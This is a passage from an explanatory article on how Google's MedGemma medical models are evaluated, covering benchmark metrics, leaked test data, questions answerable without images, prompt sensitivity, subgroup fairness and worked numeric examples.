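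MedSigLIP does not write answers, so Google measures it by AUROC. Without any labelled examples, it averaged 0.844 over 13 findings on 518 X-rays from CheXpert, compared with 0.824 for an earlier Google model built only for chest X-rays. Scores for individual findings ranged from 0.931 for lung opacity to 0.650 for a mixed category of pleural problems, with fracture at 0.708. On retinopathy, training a small classifier on MedSigLIP's image vectors raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.857.

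MedGemma 1.5 also faced tests on the kinds of input that Google had added.

| Test | Measure | Gemma 3 4B (base) | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on CT volumes | Accuracy | 54.5 | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Conditions on MRI volumes | Accuracy | 51.1 | 51.3 | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Change between two chest X-rays | Macro accuracy | 59.0 | 61.1 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
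| Boxes around structures on chest X-rays | Mean IoU | 5.7 | 3.1 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Diagnosis text for whole pathology slides | ROUGE-L | 2.3 | 2.2 | 49.4 | 12.2 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size score 38 when they share slightly more than half their area, which is enough to point a reader to the right region but not to take measurements. The CT and MRI gains are modest, and both tests use scans from the same outpatient network that supplied the training data. On slides, MedGemma 1.5 nearly matches a specialised model's score of 49.8. Its large lead over Gemini is partly a matter of wording, because the test is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, and Google also used ROUGE-L as the reward in training.

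自由時報, Redacción Médica and Faisal report MedGemma 2's scores on exams, calculations and patient records, but none that measure how well it reads images.

### Questions about an image

In visual question answering, the model receives an image with a free question, such as "Where is the opacity?" Two public collections of radiology questions, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, are the usual tests. Some questions need a yes or no, which software can check exactly. For the others, Google calculates an F1 on words:

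F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "left lower lobe". The reply "right lower lobe" names the wrong lung but scores 4/6, or 0.67, because it shares two words with the reference. The correct reply "The opacity is in the left lower lobe" scores only 6/11, or 0.55, because it is eight words long.

This measure favours models that have learned to write answers as short as the reference answers, and MedGemma was trained on examples from both collections. On SLAKE, MedGemma 1 4B scored 72.3, Gemma 3 4B 40.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.1. Brevity does not fully explain MedGemma's lead, though. On questions with fixed answers, MedGemma was right 87.6% of the time and Gemini 78.6%. On open questions, Google also measured the share of reference words that appeared in the answer, a measure that does not penalise long answers, and MedGemma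 still led by 63.3 to 40.4.

The order was different on VQA-RAD, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.2, MedGemma 1 scored 49.9 and MedGemma 1's base model scored 33.6. Some images appear in both the training and test sets of the original VQA-RAD, so Google made its own split, and the scores here are not comparable with most other published scores.

MedGemma 1.5 scored lower than its predecessor on both SLAKE (59.8) and VQA-RAD (48.1). Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.8 and 60.9, respectively. MedGemma's 12.5-point drop on SLAKE might come from changed prompts, longer answers or a real loss of skill, and word-level F1 is not enough to tell these causes apart.

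MedXpertQA is much harder. Its 2,000 questions with images resemble specialist board exams. Each has a case description and five options, so guessing would give 20%. Google did not use any of its material to train MedGemma 1. The small model answered 24.4% correctly, its base model 22.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.9% and OpenAI's o3 67.5%. Sellergren and colleagues put MedGemma's improvement on image questions outside its training data at 2.6 to 10%, but in the detailed results of the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the differences of exactly 2.6 and 10 points are for the text-only part of MedXpertQA. On the questions with images, the small model's gain over its base model was 2.1 points.

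For version 1.5, Google gives a combined score for the text and image questions, which rose from 18.8% to 26.4%. If it weighted the two parts by number of questions, as its figures for MedGemma 1 imply, version 1.5 answered about 39% of the image questions correctly. That would be a clear improvement, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% on the combined test.

### Scoring a written report

In report generation, the model receives a chest X-ray and writes the text that a radiologist would write. MedGemma has to produce both the findings (what the image shows) and the impression (the conclusion). Software then compares its text with the original report. Suppose the radiologist wrote

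"Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

and the model wrote

"Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax."

The model has put the fluid on the wrong side, which could lead a doctor to insert a needle into the wrong half of the chest. Four common measures give this pair very different scores.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Sequences of one to four words | 0.54 |
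| RadGraph F1 | Findings, body parts and the links between them | 0.73 |
| CheXpert-label F1 | Presence or absence of listed conditions | 1.00 |
| GREEN | Matching findings and clinically significant errors | 0.50 |

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, takes the share of the model's single words that also occur in the reference (5 of 6), then the share of its two-word sequences (3 of 5), three-word sequences (2 of 4) and four-word sequences (1 of 3). The score is the fourth root of the product:

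BLEU = (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

BLEU also penalizes a text that is shorter than the reference, but that penalty does not apply here. The score would drop by just as much if the model had replaced "left" with a harmless synonym.

To compute RadGraph F1, a program first marks each observation and body part in a report and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. In the radiologist's text it should find "small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion", plus "pneumothorax" marked as absent. It also finds three links: "small" describes the effusion, "left" describes the pleural space, and the effusion is in that space. The model's report matches four of the five items and two of the three links, for F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.67. A common version of RadGraph F1 averages the two scores.

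CheXpert-label F1 uses a program that reduces each report to 14 labels, such as "pleural effusion: yes". Researchers calculate an F1 for each label over the whole test set. The labels don't record left or right, so two reports that differ only in the side of a finding agree perfectly. The measure is still useful for checking whether a model misses disease, because it ignores style almost completely.

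GREEN, published in 2024, uses a language model trained to compare reports as a radiologist might. It counts the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, which include invented findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity:

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

If GREEN counts the absent pneumothorax as one match and the wrong side as one error, the score is 0.5. GREEN comes closest to measuring what a doctor cares about, but the score depends on another language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

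Suppose the model had instead written "A little fluid around the left lung. No pneumothorax." This report is correct, but its BLEU score would be zero without special adjustments because no three-word sequence matches. Its RadGraph F1 would be about 0.2, compared with 0.73 for the report that put the fluid on the wrong side.

### How much of the score is style

Google's main measure for reports is RadGraph F1, and three results for MedGemma 1 4B show how much it depends on phrasing.

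| Version of MedGemma 1 4B | RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | 21.9 |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on MIMIC-CXR reports | 30.3 |

The pretrained version had learned to write in the style of the MIMIC-CXR reports. Later training to follow instructions moved its writing back towards the general style of Gemma 3. The model probably did not become a quarter worse at reading X-rays, since the instruction-tuned version scored 88.9 on classifying images from the same hospital. After fine-tuning on the hospital's reports, its report-writing score rose by more than 8 points. Part of that gain may have come from information rather than style, because the fine-tuned model also received the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray.

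Google's comparison with general models needs the same caution. Gemini 3 Flash scored 7.4 for its reports and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.8, although Flash was slightly better at classifying MIMIC-CXR images (88.4 against 85.0). Flash presumably wrote its reports in a form that didn't suit the measure. MedGemma 1.5 scored 27.2, and its lead over Pro may come largely from matching the writing style of Boston radiologists.

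Models trained for this task differ little in their scores. MedVersa, a medical model from 2024, scored 30.0, and Google's PaliGemma 2 scored 29.5. The fine-tuned MedGemma set its record by beating MedVersa by 0.3 points. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 scored higher, at 34.6, but it writes only the findings section, and the developers of these models did not all use the same test images.

### A radiologist's review of 306 reports

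Google also had one American chest radiologist compare MedGemma 1 4B's reports with the hospital's on a five-point scale, for 306 cases from MIMIC-CXR. The radiologist read both reports alongside the original image on a diagnostic viewer. Unlike RadGraph F1, a radiologist can tell a serious error from a trivial one, and can credit the model where the hospital's report is wrong.

For 81% of the cases, the radiologist judged that MedGemma's report would lead to the same clinical decision as the original report or a better one. In a similar review of the same cases, the figure for the larger Med-Gemini was 73%. The radiologist rated MedGemma's report at least as good as the original for 68% of normal X-rays but only 49% of abnormal ones. A model that has learned the standard phrases for a healthy chest will do well on normal X-rays, but a wrong report does most harm when the X-ray is abnormal.

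The remaining 19%, about 58 reports, would have led to a worse decision. The number of cases alone leaves an uncertainty of roughly 4 points either way. Using a single radiologist adds more, because radiologists often disagree and this design cannot measure by how much. The radiologist also knew which report came from the model, and this could have made the judgements harsher or more generous, even though Google had asked for neutrality. The decisions were hypothetical, and the X-rays came from the hospital whose reports MedGemma had trained on.

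The reports came from the pretrained version. The instruction-tuned version writes differently, so the 81% may not apply to it.

### Medical exam questions

Exam questions contain only text. MedQA, the most widely used collection, has questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The model reads a short case, such as a patient with chest pain and certain blood results, and chooses one of four diagnoses or treatments. The test set has 1,273 questions, and the score is the percentage answered correctly.

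The small MedGemma scored 64.4% in version 1, 69.1% in version 1.5 and, according to Redacción Médica, 82.3% in version 2. Its share of wrong answers has halved since version 1, and it now comes close to the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 that accepts images (85.3%). Medical training probably explains only part of the latest gain, since Google also replaced Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 as the starting model. The effect of medical training is easier to isolate in version 1, because its starting model, the plain Gemma 3 4B, scored 50.7%.

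The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* includes Qwen3 VL 4B, a general vision-language model of the same size from Alibaba. The Gemma 3 figures in the table come from the earlier Google report.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Qwen3 VL 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 50.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 76.8 | 95.1 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 45.4 | 55.7 | 59.8 | 63.7 | 86.1 |
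| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 68.4 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 74.8 | 82.2 |
| MedXpertQA, text only | 11.6 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 78.2 |
| AfriMed-QA (African medical questions) | 48.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 76.0 |

Qwen beat MedGemma 1.5 on all five text tests, although it lacked MedGemma's medical training. MedGemma did better on images, scoring 76.8% on retinal photographs and 70.0% on pathology patches, compared with Qwen's 41.9% and 41.8%. General training material evidently contains plenty of medical text but few retinal or tissue images labelled by experts, so medical training helps most on images.

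Some of these results are weak evidence. The AfriMed-QA test has 25 questions, so one more correct answer adds 4 percentage points. MedXpertQA gives ten options for each text question, so guessing would score about 10%, and the small MedGemma models were not far above that. Large general models have improved quickly on the same questions, from 54.6% for o3 in Google's 2025 tests to 78.2% for Gemini 3 Pro.

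Medical training also somewhat reduced MedGemma's general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the small MedGemma 1 scored 39.1%, compared with 43.6% for its base model. The drop was larger for the 27-billion-parameter text model, which scored 60.2%, compared with 67.5% for its base model.

Choosing from a list of answers is easier than writing a treatment plan. Google had a practising cancer specialist comment on one plan that the text-only MedGemma 27B wrote for a man with advanced lung cancer. The model chose osimertinib, a drug that targets the mutation in his tumour, and the specialist agreed. But the plan left out the dose, newer drug combinations, and drugs to protect his bones.

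### Tasks with patient records

In the simplest tests of this kind, the model gets a record and a question about it. For EHRQA, Google generated artificial patients with a program called Synthea, turned their records into text and wrote questions of 42 types, some of which need several entries to answer. The records contain diagnoses, medicines and test results but no doctors' notes. Other researchers built EHRNoteQA, which has questions about real hospital discharge summaries.

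AgentClinic is closer to a consultation. The model plays the doctor and GPT-4o plays the patient. The model asks about symptoms, orders tests, reads the results and names a diagnosis, which GPT-4o then compares with the correct one. On the 215 cases based on MedQA, the text-only MedGemma 27B reached the right diagnosis 56.2% of the time, Gemma 3 27B 50.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.3% and o3 65.8%. On 200 cases based on real hospital records, MedGemma scored 46.0% and Gemma 3 35.2%. Sellergren and colleagues report this difference as a 10.8% improvement on agent tasks. The model with 4 billion parameters had trouble following the instructions.

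Human physicians scored 54.0% on the MedQA-based cases in an earlier study. MedGemma scored two points higher, but this is weak evidence that it outperforms physicians, partly because the physicians questioned a different simulated patient, run by the older GPT-4. They also typed their questions to a program, which is not how doctors usually take a history.

MedAgentBench, which Stanford researchers published in 2025, tests whether a model can carry out work in a hospital's record system. The model attempts 300 tasks by sending queries and orders to a simulated system. In one kind of task, it has to look up a patient's latest magnesium value and, if the value is low, order a replacement dose according to written instructions. The model gets credit for a task only if its final answer or order is correct.

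Google's figures for MedGemma 2, as 自由時報 gives them, compare each model with the Gemma 4 model of the same size.

| Test | Gemma 4 E4B | MedGemma 2 E4B | Gemma 4 26B | MedGemma 2 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 48.7 | 53.3 | 81.3 | 86.3 |
| MedCalc-Bench Verified | 37.9 | 59.1 | 66.2 | 72.8 |

On MedAgentBench, a score of 86.3% means 259 tasks completed, and 81.3% means 244. The 15-task difference is not much larger than chance could produce. Faisal adds that the 26B scores come from Google's own tests with the model's thinking mode on, so a hospital that turns it off to get faster answers may get lower scores. Model size mattered far more than medical training. The plain Gemma 4 26B completed 28 percentage points more of the tasks than the medically trained E4B, which failed almost half of them.

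In MedCalc-Bench, the model reads a patient's notes and works out a number that doctors calculate with a standard formula. One formula estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine from the blood. For a man of 60 who weighs 72 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.0 milligram per decilitre, it gives (140 − 60) × 72 / (72 × 1.0), or 80 millilitres per minute. The model has to know the formula, find the three values in the notes and do the arithmetic. Medical training raised E4B's score on MedCalc-Bench by 21 points, much more than on MedAgentBench. The formulas are medical knowledge, whereas much of the difficulty in MedAgentBench is in sending correct queries, which a general model can learn to do from other software.

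Google also tested whether the models could answer questions using medical papers and guidelines supplied with the prompt. Both model sizes answered more than 94% of the questions correctly, but Google has kept the test material internal.

### What fine-tuning adds

Developers can fine-tune MedGemma for a single task, and Google did so for four. For the three tasks with images, it adjusted all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model in one pass through the training data. Fine-tuning raised the RadGraph F1 of the model's reports, as described above. On a set of X-rays from outside the original training data, F1 for pneumothorax rose from 59.7 to 71.5, just below the 72.5 of UniChest, a specialised model. Accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%, because most patients in such sets have no pneumothorax and the model had already classified most of them correctly.

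Fine-tuning produced the largest gain on CRC100k, a collection of tissue patches from bowel cancer, which the model sorts by tissue type. MedGemma's F1 rose from 32.8 to 94.5, compared with 97.3 for Virchow, a specialised pathology model. MedGemma had already trained on 32.6 million tissue patches, so its image encoder could probably already distinguish most of the tissue types, and a single pass was enough to teach the language model the collection's names for them. A model that scores low without fine-tuning may therefore need only a few labelled examples to do well.

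The fourth task was EHRQA. Google applied reinforcement learning to the text-only MedGemma 27B, using questions about 42 of the artificial patients, and tested it on 19 others. Its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.6%, which cut errors by slightly more than half. The improvement was greatest on questions that require combining several entries. The tuned model, which a hospital can run on its own computers, scored between two of the largest general models on this test, o3 (92.5%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (95.4%).

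However, the training and test sets used artificial patients from the same program and questions of the same 42 types. MedGemma 1.5 gives an idea of how far such training carries over. Google included EHRQA questions in its training, and it scored 89.6% on EHRQA, up from 67.6% for the small MedGemma 1. On EHRNoteQA, which uses real discharge summaries, it scored 80.4%, up from 79.4%.

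## What benchmark scores leave out

MedGemma 1.5 improved on artificial patient records but barely improved on real ones, so a high score can reflect how closely a test resembles the training material. Scores can also be misleading when the test's labels are wrong or when a model can answer the questions without the image.

### Test images that also appear in training data

In the original version of VQA-RAD, some images appear in both the training and test sets, but with different questions. For example, an X-ray might appear with "Which side is the pneumothorax on?" in the training set and "Is there a pneumothorax?" in the test set. A model that has memorised the training example can answer "yes" even if it could not recognise a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in any other patient.

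Google's new split keeps VQA-RAD's test images out of MedGemma's own medical training. A general model may still have been trained on them, because VQA-RAD has been public since 2018. Such training could partly explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead of about four points over MedGemma 1 on this test, but outsiders can't check because the developers of large general models don't publish their full training data.

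Sellergren and colleagues observe that newer models tend to do better on older public tests, and they name both real progress and leaked test data as possible reasons. Private tests help to separate the two. For example, leaked public data would not easily explain Gemini 3 Pro's large gain over its predecessor on Google's private pathology patches. However, other researchers can't check a private test for mistakes. In the MedGemma 1 model card, Google advises developers to validate the model on data that isn't public, and a hospital's own recent images would qualify.

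### Labels that software took from reports

The software that produced the original MIMIC-CXR labels processes only the radiologist's report, never the image. If a radiologist leaves out an enlarged heart because the patient's doctors already know about it, the label will not record it.

The choice between the two MIMIC-CXR tests can change both the scores and which model ranks higher. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on the images whose labels radiologists had checked. On the test with software-generated labels, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* puts Pro ahead by 39.4 to 37.8. The two tests use different images and the margins are small, but a hospital choosing between these models by score would pick a different one depending on the test.

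*Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2020) compared the labels in NIH ChestX-ray14 with the images. Positive disease labels were correct less often than the dataset's documentation stated, mostly by 10 to 30%. Google avoids this problem in its NIH test by using 1,962 images that radiologists relabelled.

Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can score well by detecting something that often accompanies a disease instead of the disease itself. Many patients with a pneumothorax in the NIH dataset already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that a classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, the group for whom a diagnosis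 matters most. That was an older image classifier. MedGemma may rely less on drains, but a single F1 score for all pneumothorax cases can't show whether it does.

Testing one condition at a time can also overlook a model's mistakes on other conditions, as an example in the *MedGemma Technical Report* shows. MedGemma correctly described a large pneumothorax on the left, with a chest tube in place, but mentioned only "a possible nodule" on the right. The radiologist's report described multiple nodules in the right lung that were highly suspicious for spreading cancer. The model would get full credit on a test that covered only pneumothorax.

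### Questions that need no image

Many test questions come with a case description, which may reveal the diagnosis. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* by removing the images from medical quiz questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from about 81% to 68% on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image challenges, and from about 87% to 83% on a similar set from the journal *JAMA*.

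A good doctor could also guess some diagnoses from the history alone, so these results don't prove that GPT-5 ignores images. The team therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. With the image removed, GPT-5 still got about 38% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options. It may have memorised some questions or used hints in the wording of the right and wrong options.

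In their most telling test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct, but left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy dropped from about 83% to 52%, which suggests that on many questions it had linked the answer to the wording rather than the picture.

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and these percentages don't apply to its successors. But the questions are still flawed, and a model with more medical knowledge may be even better at guessing the answers from the text. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) reached first place on a standard set of chest X-ray questions with a model that had received no images. They also found that when leading general models were asked about an image that wasn't attached, they often described one in detail and tended to report disease.

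According to Sellergren and colleagues, MedGemma ranks among the top three models on ReXVQA, a public set of chest X-ray questions. Without a text-only score for comparison, it is hard to know how much of that result comes from reading X-rays.

Google's chest X-ray classification tests are less vulnerable to guessing without the image. The question is the same for every image, so a model that couldn't see the image could do no better than give the same answer each time. The skin test is more vulnerable, even though it has no case description. Its photographs cover 136 conditions. If Google drew the random wrong options evenly from these, most of them would be rare diseases, while the right answer would usually be a common one. Suppose the ten most common conditions account for 60% of the patients. A program that always chose the most common condition among the options would then be right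 more than half the time without an image. The plain Gemma 3 4B scored 52.5% on this test, so its score may reflect little ability to interpret skin photographs.

### Prompt wording, option order and a missing marker

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options. On the 175 questions with the image removed, this alone reduced GPT-5's accuracy from about 38% to 32%, a net loss of ten correct answers. The medical content had not changed, so some of the model's answers must have depended on the order of the options.

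Google warns that MedGemma's training may have made it more sensitive to the exact prompt than Gemma 3. A plausible reason is that the medical training used a limited range of question formats. Google chose MedGemma 1.5's prompts by trying them on training and validation data, which a hospital without labelled images of its own cannot do. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, telling the general models that they were "a helpful radiology assistant" could improve their scores too.

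Google's publications report different scores for the same models, even on MedQA, a fixed set of exam questions. The table compares results from the 2025 technical report and the 2026 journal paper.

| Model | *MedGemma Technical Report* | Sellergren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1 4B | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.7 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 91.0 |
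| o3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two tests, but Gemma 3's weights are public and fixed, so its higher score must come from the prompt, the settings or chance. The higher score reduces the apparent benefit of medical training from 13.7 points to 11.7.

The software around a model can also affect its performance. When Google released MedGemma 4B on 20 May 2025, the model's vocabulary lacked the marker for the end of an image. This slightly reduced its performance on tasks that combine images and text until Google corrected the error on 9 July. InfoQ (2025) reported in May that the clinician Vikas Gaur had given the model a chest X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and the model had called it normal. One X-ray is not enough to estimate an error rate, and Gaur was using the faulty release, but a missed case of tuberculosis is the kind of error that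 matters most in screening.

Real use also involves follow-up questions. The *MedGemma 1.5 model card* on Hugging Face warns that the model has not been evaluated or optimised for multi-turn conversations. The published scores therefore do not measure how well it handles a doctor's follow-up such as "Are you sure about the left side?"

### Choosing from a list and making a diagnosis

A list of options removes much of the work of diagnosis. On the skin test, suppose a model ranks the correct condition above any given wrong one 90% of the time. Its chance of beating three random wrong options is about

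0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

which is close to the 71.8% and 73.5% that MedGemma 1 and 1.5 scored. With all 136 conditions to consider, the same model would on average rank 13 or 14 wrong conditions above the right one. It would look competent on the test and be of little use to a doctor who wanted a short list of likely diagnoses. MedGemma may do better than this on common conditions and worse on rare ones, but the four-option score can't settle the matter.

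The pathology test measures whether the model can classify tissue, but not whether it can find a small tumour on a large slide. Google cut the test's 450 patches from areas of the slides that pathologists had already marked and labelled.

Medical training can raise a model's multiple-choice score without clearly making its free-text answers more accurate. Sellergren and colleagues had three physicians rate answers from MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B to 130 open-ended medical questions, which gave 390 ratings per model. The physicians judged the answer factually inaccurate in 60 ratings (15.4%) for MedGemma 4B and 72 (18.5%) for Gemma 3 4B, a difference that could be due to chance. On the multiple-choice MedQA, medical training raised MedGemma 4B's score by more than 11 points.

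Radiology tests without answer options are harder still. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI cases and asked for a diagnosis in free text. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%. GPT-5 scored about 81% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions. The two sets of cases differ in difficulty, but the journal's answer options and written case histories probably account for a good part of the gap.

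The first general models tested did worse than trainees, but newer models soon did better. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same 50 cases, six points above the trainees, which is a lead of only three cases. It scored 32 points below the radiologists, though that gap may now be smaller because developers have since released several stronger models.

### How far the scores carry over to new data

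Sellergren and colleagues gave MedGemma medical images in 11 tests, only three of which used out-of-distribution data. The table groups the ten tests that do not involve writing reports. The last column shows how many points higher the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1 scored than Gemma 3 4B.

| Test | Origin of the test data | MedGemma 1 4B | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Internal to Google, in-distribution | 64.9 | 50.5 |
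| Pathology patches | Internal to Google, in-distribution | 69.8 | 32.7 |
| Skin | Internal to Google, in-distribution | 71.8 | 19.3 |
| SLAKE | Public, in-distribution | 72.3 | 32.1 |
| VQA-RAD | Public, in-distribution | 49.9 | 16.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR, original labels | Public, in-distribution | 40.5 | 13.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR, checked labels | Public, in-distribution | 88.9 | 7.7 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | Public, out-of-distribution | 50.1 | 18.1 |
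| CheXpert | Public, out-of-distribution | 48.1 | 15.5 |
| MedXpertQA, image questions | Public, out-of-distribution | 24.4 | 2.1 |

MedGemma gained most on tests drawn from sources it had trained on, and least on exam questions that were entirely new to it. Chest X-rays are an exception, because it gained at least as much on CheXpert and the NIH images as on MIMIC-CXR. This is good evidence that it learned something about chest X-rays in general, not only about those from one Boston hospital. The fall in its F1 score from 88.9 on MIMIC-CXR to 48.1 on CheXpert doesn't measure how much skill it loses at a new hospital, because the scores come from different test sets.

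The fine-tuning results support the more favourable reading. Sellergren and colleagues fine-tuned both models on three datasets that MedGemma had not been trained on. MedGemma generally did better than Gemma 3, especially when they used only a tenth of the available data. On a pneumothorax dataset, Gemma 3, but not MedGemma, ended up giving every X-ray the more common label.

More training data from another country did not improve the out-of-distribution scores, though. After Google added the Indian X-rays for MedGemma 1.5, the model's CheXpert score barely changed and its score on the NIH images fell by 1.7 points. The image encoder was frozen, so the new images could change only how the language model used the encoder's output. They may have improved results for Indian patients, but neither test includes many of them.

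Both of these tests come from American institutions. A source that the developers did not use can still have similar patients, scanners and reporting habits. Mehmood and colleagues point out that many influential evaluations in this field rely on chest X-rays from a single institution, with few children, few non-English speakers and few patients from poorer countries.

### Evaluations by people outside Google

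Because MedGemma's weights are public, other researchers can run it on images they choose. ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, scores models from many developers in the same way. Sellergren and colleagues report the leaderboard's results as of 9 February 2026. MedGemma 4B had the highest GREEN score on two collections, with 0.566 on ReXGradient, which comes from several American health systems, and 0.724 on IU-Xray, from Indiana University. It ranked in the middle on MIMIC and CheXpert Plus.

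The first places count in MedGemma's favour because it had not trained on either of those collections. Its middling rank on MIMIC is surprising, since it had trained on reports from the same hospital, and may reflect the more general writing style of the instruction-tuned version. A GREEN score of 0.566 can also include many errors, since a report with 13 matching findings and 10 clinically significant errors would score about the same.

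ReXrank compares a model's text with reports that radiologists wrote. It does not measure whether doctors who use the model make better decisions, or how often they notice its mistakes. Evidence of this kind is scarce across the field. Mehmood and colleagues examined 13 representative vision-language studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that four included an evaluation by human experts. None reported how quickly the model produced its answers, which affects whether an emergency department could use it. The 13 studies are a small selection, and all predate MedGemma.

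Google's benchmark scores for MedGemma do not automatically apply to models derived from it, because fine-tuning can change a model's errors. Faisal's article mentions more than 1,000 such models. It also reports that AIIMS, a large public hospital in New Delhi, is adapting MedGemma to sort outpatients by urgency and screen for skin disease, and that Jacaranda Health has fine-tuned it for a text-message service for mothers in Tanzania. The article gives no accuracy figures for either project.

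### What Google discloses about patient groups

Google gives no results by sex, age, race or skin tone in the MedGemma 1 model card. The main results tables in the *MedGemma Technical Report*, the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* and the paper by Sellergren and colleagues give each model one score per test for all patients combined. The MedGemma 2 scores in Faisal's article are also overall figures.

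A single score can hide a large difference between patient groups. Black patients make up 16% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR. If a model found 70% of the sick patients in a group of that size and 90% of the other sick patients, its overall sensitivity would still be about 87%, assuming that disease was equally common inside and outside the group.

Google tested MedGemma for what it calls representational harms, which include bias, stereotyping and harmful associations. It reports safe levels of performance on prompts that were mostly in English. These tests check for offensive or prejudiced content, so a model could pass all of them and still miss pneumonia more often in women than in men.

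The company leaves it to developers who build on the model to test error rates. It asks them to validate their products on data that represents the intended patients, and gives age, sex, gender, medical condition and imaging device as examples. Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that "subtle forms of distribution bias in training data" remain a problem to address.

Google states that MedGemma 1 is not a finished medical product. Its outputs are "not intended to directly inform clinical diagnosis, patient management decisions, treatment recommendations" or other direct clinical uses, and developers must verify them independently. Google DeepMind repeats this limit on its page for MedGemma 1.5, but the same page lists support for "triaging, and clinical decisions" among the possible uses. The two statements are compatible if a developer adapts and validates the model first. Mohta and Golden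 present MedGemma 2 as a basis for clinical tools, and according to Faisal, Google says that clinicians must oversee and verify what those tools produce.

Google could not reliably compare patient groups just by splitting its existing scores, because some of its tests are too small. The CheXpert test has 668 images, and about 33 of them would be from Black patients if their share is 5%, as it is in the whole collection. Suppose ten of these, each from a different patient, show a pleural effusion and the model detects eight. Its measured sensitivity for the group would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

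## How fairness between patient groups is measured

Fairness studies usually calculate a performance measure, such as sensitivity, separately for each patient group and report how much the groups differ. The result depends heavily on the measure. The same set of predictions can have equal AUROC for two groups, but higher sensitivity for one and higher accuracy for the other.

### Equal AUROC, unequal misses

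In a simplified example, a model scores chest X-rays for pleural effusion in two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 200 who have the condition. The model gives only three different scores in each group. Every score in group B is 0.1 lower than the corresponding score in group A, perhaps because most of group B's X-rays come from a different type of machine.

| Score in group A | Score in group B | Sick patients per group | Healthy patients per group |
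|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 160 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 608 |

The model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well within each group, so the AUROC is 0.87 in both. But a hospital still has to choose a threshold. If it flags every patient with a score above 0.45, it flags the patients in the first two rows of the table in group A but only those in the first row in group B.

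| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick and flagged (true positives, TP) | 180 | 160 |
| Sick and missed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 40 |
| Healthy and flagged (false positives, FP) | 192 | 96 |
| Healthy and not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 608 | 704 |

The model now misses 10% of the sick patients in group A and 20% in group B. A threshold of 0.35 for group B would remove the difference, but the hospital would have to record each patient's group and apply a different threshold to each group.

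*FairEnc* (2026), a paper on detecting glaucoma, may contain a real case of shifted scores. FairCLIP, a matching model trained to narrow gaps, had an AUROC of 72.9% overall but 73.4% to 74.2% within each of three racial groups. The overall figure can fall below every group's figure when score levels differ between groups, because it also compares sick patients in one group with healthy patients in another.

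### Measures based on counting errors

The table applies the common measures to groups A and B. A measure counts as satisfied when the two groups have the same value.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis gap | False-negative rate, FN / (TP + FN) | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity, TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 80% | 10 |
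| Equalised odds | Sensitivity, and false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 90% and 24% | 80% and 12% | 10 and 12 |
| Predictive parity | Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 48% | 63% | 14 |
| Accuracy gap | Accuracy, (TP + TN) / all patients | 79% | 86% | 8 |

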